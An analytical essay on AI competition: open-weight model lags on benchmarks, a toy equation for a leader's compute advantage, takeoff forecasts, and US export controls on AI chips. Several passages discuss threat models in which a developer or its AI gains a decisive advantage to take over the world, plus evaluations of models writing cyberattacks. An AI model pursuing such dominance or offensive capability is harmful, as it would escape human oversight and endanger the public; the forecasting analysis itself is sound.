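The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers models available on December 3, 2026. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first matched its score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

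The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind when it was released about 100 days earlier. If no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 before K3.1 Pro came out, the lag rose from 95 days to about 195 and averaged almost five months. The lag is therefore shortest on release day, so that is the most flattering figure for a developer to quote.

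Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model's lead could plausibly be due to chance. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher.

The larger dispute is over which benchmarks to use. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI estimated about eight months.

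V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests, partly because both models got nearly everything right. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as V4 Pro's. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it can't have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad.

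A post on the forum LessWrong analyzed 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The difference suggests that developers of open-weight models train for public tests or let some of the questions into their training data.

Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The developers of some closed models may have seen questions from supposedly private tests. Even so, the longer estimates are probably the better guide to ordinary work, because an office job is more like an unfamiliar test than one the developer has practiced for. Second Thoughts also puts the lag for Chinese models closer to eight months than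 to the usual estimate of three to six.

In hacking, which is easier to test automatically, the lag is somewhat shorter. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated it at four months for short tasks and seven for long attacks on simulated networks, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the Kimi model with one Anthropic had released in June and found that the gap had broadly held.

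An average can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) asked Kimi K3 to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the software, whereas the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so a defender should pay more attention to a follower's first success than to its average.

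The capability takes longer to reach people with a single consumer chip. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one had caught up with the best models within a year. If scores overstate these models' abilities too, the true lag could be well over a year.

All these measurements give the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. Forecasters want to know how long followers will take to match today's leader, and that will take longer if the leader is speeding up. Forecasters also have to add any months of private use before release.

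### When an S-shaped curve is the better model

Economists often describe the spread of a new technology with an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as people learn from earlier users, and levels off when most of those who want it have it. The usual formula for the share of eventual users at time *t* is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where *m* is the date when half of them have adopted it and *k* is the speed. If *k* is 2 per year, going from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 years.

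Falling costs can produce a similar curve. Suppose ten organizations could spend a tenth of the leader's budget, another 100 could spend a hundredth, another 1,000 could spend a thousandth, and nobody else is interested. If costs fall tenfold a year, the number that can train the system is ten after one year, 110 after two and 1,110 after three, when growth stops. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the curve's shape whether money or learning is holding adoption back.

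The cost formula is for estimating who can build the system. An S-shaped curve is more useful once people can buy access or download the parameters, because adoption then depends more on trust, habit and the work of fitting the system into a business. According to Second Thoughts, the web spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and phone lines. An apparently general system would have a similar advantage in offices, where most work is already done on computers.

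A low price won't guarantee adoption, though. AISI found that, at advertised prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks both models could reliably solve. Yet Second Thoughts reports that cheap Chinese services have won little of the market.

For dangerous uses, the start of the curve matters much more than the middle. With *k* at 2, the first 0.1% of eventual users get the system almost three and a half years before it reaches half of them. A few criminals could do serious harm in that time, and they don't need the best model. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

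### A worked forecast

Suppose a company develops an apparently general system in month 0 and starts selling access in month 3. A well-funded open-weight developer matches it eight months later, in month 11, and publishes the parameters. Anyone with a few suitable chips can then run the open-weight model. A model that runs on consumer chips might match the original system around month 15, or later if benchmark scores overstate the model's ability.

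If no follower releases its parameters and no one steals them, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget that has to find the methods itself would need two to four years. Most of the difference between that and month 11 comes from one company's decision to release its parameters. Whether open-weight developers keep releasing their best models therefore deserves at least as much of a forecaster's attention as the rate of algorithmic progress.

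If the leader never sells access, followers can't train on its system's outputs or compare their models with it. They may still hire the leader's staff or work out its methods from what it reveals. Current measurements can't show how much longer followers would take to catch up, because developers chose to release every leading model measured.

### Lags in earlier technology races

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of when countries acquired nuclear weapons, satellites and other strategic technologies. Historical dates for four of these technologies give the following lags between countries.

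| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 4 years later | Britain, 7 years later |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 9 months later | Britain, 5 years later |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 4 months later | France, 8 years later |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1 month later | China, 42 years later |

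Current AI lags of roughly three to ten months are well within the historical range for second place. Some of the shortest lags in that range count a lesser achievement as a match. The first American astronaut flew a 15-minute arc without going into orbit, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the two-stage bomb the United States had tested. Counting only equivalent achievements gives lags of ten months for orbital flight and three years for the two-stage bomb. The choice of test can change the measured lag several times over, as it can with AI benchmarks.

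The third country usually took far longer, but AI looks different, with several companies within a year of the leader. This is partly because fewer countries wanted to launch astronauts than companies want to sell AI. The earlier technologies were also harder to copy. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies had obtained detailed American bomb designs, but both countries still had to build plants to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's parameters needs only enough chips to run it.

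## Combining the estimates: does the leader pull away?

While followers copy and catch up, the leader keeps adding chips and improving its software. Forecasting whether the gap grows or shrinks requires combining both processes in one calculation. The equation below is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data, but it shows which of the earlier estimates matter most.

### One equation for the lead

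Let *D* be the leader's advantage in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. If *D* is 1, the leader has ten times as much as the follower, and if *D* is 2, it has 100 times as much. Let *g*ₗ and *g*ᶠ be the yearly growth that the leader and the follower achieve by their own efforts, also in factors of ten, and let *λ* be the rate at which the leader's methods leak. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=(g_L-g_F)-\lambda D$$

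With a leak rate of 0.5 a year and equal growth, a tenfold advantage would shrink to fourfold in a year. If the growth rates differ, *D* settles where leakage cancels out the leader's faster growth:

$$D^*=\frac{g_L-g_F}{\lambda},\qquad D(t)=D^*+(D_0-D^*)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Two AI safety researchers, Greenblatt and Mallen, estimate recent growth at about fourfold a year for hardware and three- to fourfold for software. With the lower software figure, combined growth is 12-fold a year, or 1.08 factors of ten. At that pace, a follower almost six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute, so *D* starts at 0.5 in all three cases.

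In the first case, chips are scarce and methods leak slowly. The leader's chips grow fourfold a year, but the follower's only double because the leader outbids it. In the second, methods leak quickly and chips are plentiful, so the follower's chips grow threefold a year. In both cases, each side's own research makes its software three times better every year.

The third case has a strong software feedback loop. Both sides' chips grow fourfold, but the leader's AI improves its software 30-fold a year while the follower still manages threefold.

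| Case | Growth difference | Leak rate | Advantage after 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, slow leakage | 0.30 | 0.3 | 4.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 10-fold | 11 months |
| Plentiful chips, fast leakage | 0.12 | 1.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1 month |
| Strong feedback loop | 1.00 | 0.5 | 12-fold | 46-fold | 100-fold | 12 months |

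The last column is *D* divided by the leader's growth rate. The first and third cases end with nearly the same lag, although the leader's advantage is ten times larger in the third. A year's lag is a much larger gap when the leader is progressing faster, so a forecast given only in months can hide most of the difference.

### Which input matters most

Doubling the growth difference has the same effect on the eventual advantage as halving the leak rate, so their relative importance depends on how uncertain each one is. With a growth difference of 0.3 and a leak rate of 0.5, the leader ends up with a fourfold advantage. If the follower's chips grow threefold instead of twofold, the advantage falls to 1.8-fold. Raising the leak rate from 0.3 to 1.5 lowers the advantage from 10-fold to 1.6-fold. Adding the feedback loop from the third case raises the advantage to 400-fold.

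The feedback loop therefore changes the result most, and forecasters know less about it than about any other input. Even with the loop running, a leak rate of 1.5 limits the eventual advantage to about sevenfold.

In one respect, the equation overstates how much leaks help followers, because leaked methods don't give them any chips. In the first case, all of the leader's extra growth comes from hardware. If its starting advantage was also in hardware, and only software leaked, it would be 25-fold ahead after three years, compared with 6.3-fold in the table. The lead could not keep growing this way for long, because the leader would run out of chips to take from other buyers.

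Software progress may also run out. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues consider AI that speeds up algorithmic research 100-fold. They suggest that the cost of reaching a given capability might halve only five to ten times before progress levels off, a 32- to 1,000-fold gain within weeks or months. A follower could then close the software gap by reaching the same plateau later. The leader would have a large but temporary advantage, and how much it matters would depend on what the leader does before the follower catches up.

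### Davidson's compute-centric model

The best-known attempt to combine these estimates is Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute in the largest training run, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times more seemed plausible.

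Davidson calculates effective compute as

$$\text{software efficiency}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{dollars spent}$$

so the growth rates of the three parts add up. Spending jumps when companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could be worth, which the model assumes will happen once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI computing doubles every three years, research budgets grow faster, and the largest training run takes a rising share of the world's chips until it reaches a cap.

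Davidson says that share grows threefold a year, but also gives a continuous rate of 72%, which is only about twofold a year. The lower figure fits the stated total growth of about 0.7 factors of ten a year. Total growth falls to 0.4 factors of ten a year when the share stops rising. Crossing the whole distance takes about eight years.

AI also speeds up the research in the full model. If it automates a fraction *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor between

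$$\frac{1}{1-x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating half of all tasks raises output two- to eightfold. The lower figure counts only the people who move to the remaining tasks. The higher one also includes an unlimited number of AIs working on the automated tasks, though the remaining human work still limits their effect. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, automation cuts the crossing from about 12 years to five. When Davidson varied all the inputs, the median fell to three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Anyone can try other inputs in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

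Investment has already jumped, earlier and by more than Davidson expected. Davidson thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks in 2023, yet production of AI chips rose sixfold that year. World AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and chips have become about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, so spending must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, compared with the 1.26-fold assumed in Davidson's model.

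The largest training runs also grew quickly at first. Training Grok-3 took 22 times as many operations as training GPT-4 had 23 months earlier, which is growth of 0.7 factors of ten a year, not counting software improvements. Growth may have stalled after that. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5 in the year after its release, though they were very unsure.

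Davidson models the largest training run in the world rather than a race, but his figures can be used to estimate how far a rival would fall behind by reacting late. In the model, the rising share of chips adds about 0.3 factors of ten a year. A rival that reacts six months late would lose 0.16 factors of ten, which widens the compute gap by a factor of about 1.4. A slow reaction would therefore set a rival back substantially mainly if spending rises much faster than Davidson assumed, or if the leader's research is already accelerating.

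A lag also matters more when the transition is faster. A rival three months behind trails by about a twelfth of the transition if it takes three years, and by almost a third if it takes 0.8 years. Davidson concludes in *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study, that a faster transition gives progress less time to spread, so fewer actors will matter and one is more likely to dominate.

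### AI 2027 and China's pooled chips

*AI 2027* describes a race in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads its American competitors by three to nine months and a Chinese company, DeepCent, by about six. In mid-2026 China's political leader commits to a national AI effort. The country's best researchers gradually join one group led by DeepCent. That group soon has almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power plant.

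The hardware estimates come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's stock would grow 3.4-fold a year, and China's share of the world total would stay at around 12%.

China's pooling of its compute matters more in this forecast than its total share. At the end of 2024, Chinese projects aimed at general AI used 2% or 3% of the world's compute (Dean gives both figures), and the leading American company used 5%. By the end of 2027, the Chinese effort has 12% and the leader has 20%, or 1.7 times as much. If the Chinese projects had stayed at 2% or 3%, the leader would have had seven to ten times as much. Redirecting chips China already has lowers *D* by 0.6 to 0.8, more than most of the leaks considered above would in a year.

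China also steals the parameters of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. A theft like this differs from a steady leak because it cuts *D* at once to roughly the leader's advantage in chips. The leader then has to rebuild its software advantage.

Dean's growth rates also allow a rough estimate of the leak rate. The leading company's compute grows 0.18 factors of ten a year faster than China's total. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind and the frontier moves 1.08 factors of ten a year, *D* is between 0.36 and 0.72. A constant gap of that size would require a leak rate between 0.25 and 0.5. The true rate could be quite different, because the gap may not be constant and Chinese developers' own compute may not have grown in line with the country's total. Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' closeness to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying from American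 models. If that is right, the leak rate could fall a lot once companies block the copying. However, Anthropic competes with these developers and has an interest in making this claim.

The compute forecasts have held up well. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate is 20 million. Dean also expected the leading company to use 4 million on average in 2026. If OpenAI's stock grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.74 million to 7 million that year, as outside forecasts suggest, it averaged about 3.8 million.

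China's share is harder to check. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which adapts the scenario's estimates for Europe, cites a figure of 11.5% from Epoch AI's data, measured by chip power use. Chinese-designed chips tend to do less work per watt, so China's share of actual computing is probably lower. But the data leave out smuggled chips, which would raise the share.

The actual race has gone differently from the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. At recent growth rates, that gap gives the leader at most a 1.5-fold advantage, close to the case with plentiful chips and fast leakage. They estimated that AI overall was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

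By August the pace looked more like 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). China had apparently not pooled its projects or prioritized acquiring compute. Lifland and colleagues found China about four months behind on Epoch AI's capability index but suspected that the true gap was larger, since four months would imply that China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If China still hasn't pooled its chips, it could do so after a convincing demonstration, and a forecast that simply extends its current position would not account for that.

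The same update made the group's model forecast somewhat slower progress, because earlier versions had left out the time needed to train a new model with AI-driven software improvements. The update also included a simple estimate of when AI will take over coding. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI already doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI once coding is 20 times faster. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. But evidence for the starting speedup varies widely. A METR study found one as low as 1.04-fold, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged fourfold.

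### Can a gradual transition leave one actor dominant?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a gradual transition could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. During the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could probably have done this. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years or even a few months might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company could try to keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries.

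Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a company could afford to hoard its technology. Companies that sell their technology use the money to develop more of it, so one that refused to sell would run short of funds and fall behind. To have more compute than everyone else combined, it would need a large fraction of all the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states than a company. But he accepted that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

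Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies had funded unprofitable AI laboratories for years. A government could go further and tax a booming AI industry to pay for a secret project. Another participant suggested that a company might sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with search. AI companies now do this, although customers can still train their own models on the AI's answers.

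In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain combines the two. The share of its compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, but its total compute grows so much that the number of chips serving them still rises more than 20-fold. A company can therefore keep its best system for research and pay for it by selling weaker ones, at least while those are good enough to attract customers.

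In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of the argument, explaining that the original post had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project hoards its ideas, they are like identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. Both speed up while the distance grows only slightly, so the time gap shrinks dramatically.

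A three-year lead at the start of the transition might thus shrink to a few months. If progress became ten times faster, keeping the lead at three years would be nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

One reader then asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. *D* is closer to a lead in ideas. If progress speeds up tenfold for everyone and *D* stays the same, the lag falls to a tenth, but the leader is no weaker relative to its rival. It also hasn't gained the much larger advantage that the original argument needed. To gain that, the leader has to produce a good part of the acceleration itself and keep the results secret.

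Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the compute used by the five largest American developers. That is close to 30%, but a company's share of compute is only a rough guide to its share of research. Kokotajlo thought the company could use its technology to lobby its way into control of a government, and didn't expect it to fight one.

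In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers this question for whole countries. If growth keeps accelerating after general AI arrives, a country that starts ahead gets further ahead every year and could end up producing over 99% of the world's output. One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries could keep up by copying.

A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would become much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the project. If so, the leak rate would fall just as the feedback loop raised the growth difference. In the third case above, lowering the leak rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the leader's advantage from 12-fold to 25-fold after one year, and from 46-fold to over 900-fold after three years.

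But secrets held in AI systems are only as safe as those systems. Lifland and colleagues judged in August 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against current AI agents. A thief could still take a whole model in one operation.

Christiano's argument about money is strongest if the leader has to expand the world's chip production to stay ahead. The leader would then depend on customers, factories and foreign suppliers, all of whom would see what was happening and could demand a say. Greenblatt and Mallen consider whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They put the chance that this will be feasible at about 75%, assuming that AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, and the chance that it will happen at about 60%. They think they might well revise both numbers.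 If they are right, a leader could become dominant before it needed much from the wider economy.

### Success that already feeds itself

The leader can also gain from a feedback loop that doesn't involve AI doing research. Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts that OpenAI and Anthropic have been ahead for several years because early success attracted investors, customers and talented staff, who brought more success. This loop began before AI tools could speed up research much. Google, Meta and xAI could also spend billions on models, but in Newman's view they had failed to keep up as of May 2026. Several Google engineers reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them stop using Anthropic's coding tools.

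Lifland and colleagues find that the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which is now rising by about 15 points a year. If the same relation held between companies, a company six months ahead would earn about three times as much as its rival. The difference could be larger, because customers often want only the best model, or smaller, because many will stay with their current supplier.

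To include this in the lead equation, suppose that the leader's growth advantage has a fixed part *a* and a part that rises with its lead, *fD*. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=a+fD-\lambda D$$

If *f* is less than *λ*, the advantage still levels off, at *a*/(*λ* − *f*). With *a* at 0.1 and *λ* at 0.5, it levels off at 1.6-fold without feedback and at tenfold if *f* is 0.4. If *f* is 0.6, it never levels off. A leader pulls away only if *f* is at least *λ*, whether the feedback comes from revenue or from AI research.

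Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has met this condition against the other. OpenAI led for three years after ChatGPT, lost ground to Anthropic in late 2025, and was about level again by May 2026. Newman expects the two to keep trading places and at least one of them to stay ahead of everyone else for the next few years. Even a startup with a better approach might not change that, because the leaders could probably adopt the same approach.

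Newman also points out that in May 2026 only Anthropic's engineers could use its best model, Mythos, for their everyday work. As AI does more of the research, this private access becomes more valuable, which raises *f*. If one company's lead over the other kept growing through several rounds of new models, that would suggest *f* had risen above *λ*.

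## Controlling who obtains AI chips

Stolen parameters and leaked methods are useful only to someone with chips to run them on, so a government that wants to slow a rival can start by restricting the rival's access to AI chips. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Where a government can deny access

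An AI chip passes through many companies before a developer can use it. A government can step in at five points:

- Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. China can't buy the most advanced ones, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC.
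- Advanced factories can make chips for designers in other countries. A teardown found that Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC.
- High-bandwidth memory keeps the processor supplied with data. The 910C's came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.
- Finished chips need a buyer, and a government can require a license for the sale.
- Rented access lets a company use chips it doesn't own. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one.

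Memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use slower memory because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

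### US controls before November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment on October 7, 2022 (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It tightened them a year later. In December 2024 it extended them to more equipment (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024) and to high-bandwidth memory (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025 it required chip factories and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully.

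That month the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered the parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on sales to China has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of better chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter has to show that the computing power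 it sends to China won't exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States.

The current rules may no longer apply when a general system appears, because a trade negotiation or a scandal can change them within months.

### The remote access rule

BIS made its interim rule public on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19. Until then, a company headquartered in China needed a license to obtain advanced AI chips even outside China, but an operator from another country could buy the chips and rent them to that company. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power available to China this way at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

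The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. BIS will review applications case by case.

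The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a license to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already serving such companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they provide monthly reports with their shipments, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from a restricted country isn't a data center chip. It formally repeals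 most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

The limit for "significant" access is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For H100s, which reach their highest TPP in 8-bit arithmetic, the limit works out to

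$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979\times 8}\approx 760\text{ chips}$$

Nvidia's newer B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so about 220 of them, or three racks, reach the limit.

Running for 100 days at 21% of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, and a tiny fraction of the compute used in a 2026 frontier training run. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a leading model on rented chips without a license.

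The BIS rule is less of an obstacle to running a finished model than to training one. BIS adds up the chips in one data center, or in several that operate as a linked whole, but copies of a model don't need to be linked to each other. 760 H100e could hold about 38 copies of a model the size of Reflection AI's Beam, each serving many users. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models abroad, which fits this difference.

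SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the rule delayed or cancelled. The 300 megawatts of capacity left without tenants could power about 270,000 H100 equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power. American developers can now rent those chips, so the rule helps the leader as well as hurting the follower.

The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute. Licenses also depend on politics. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that President Trump left for Asia the day BIS announced the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce.

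### How many chips get through

Smuggling supplies a large part of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China at the time, and roughly what SpaceXAI was using. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

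The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone cover almost 300,000 H100e, but courts haven't yet tested most of them, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all cases, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Another check is to compare the two sides' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*.

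SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At OpenAI's ratio of H100e to power, that is about 1.4 million H100e, near the top of Epoch's interval. The SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is also evidence that they restrict supply. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get the chips legally.

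### What the controls have changed

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production records. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a similar share for China, since 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents and about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production together make 9% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025.

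The controls can't explain the whole difference. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips in any case. But Chinese buyers have paid heavily for the chips they could get. They imported almost $18 billion of H20s, which add up to only 220,000 H100e. That is about $82,000 per H100e, when AI capital spending worldwide comes to about $30,000, buildings included. (The H20 is better at running models than its speed suggests, so the buyers got more for their money than this implies.)

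Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites and shows what the country can build with its own chip designs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public records to estimate that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

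| | Horinger, August 2026 | Horinger, early 2028 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 141,000 H100e |
| Power for computing | 170 megawatts | 351 megawatts |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $13.3 billion |

The figures, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, work out to about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100e in August, roughly twice the power OpenAI's chips need. China has plenty of electricity, so the power is less of a problem than the money and the shortage of chips. Even the projected site would have only a tenth of the compute SpaceX was planning for Colossus 2. Horinger also appears to use the 910C, which contains foreign dies and memory, so it isn't a purely domestic achievement.

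Huawei's total output is similarly small. Epoch AI expects the company to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as China's usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### How much time denial buys

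The formula for a smaller follower's lag also works here. If a control divides a rival's compute by *R*, and the rival's effective compute otherwise grows *G*-fold a year, the delay is ln *R* / ln *G* years. If each year the rival's chips double and its software gets three times better, *G* is 6. Halving its compute then delays the rival by about five months, and cutting its compute to a tenth delays it by about 15 months.

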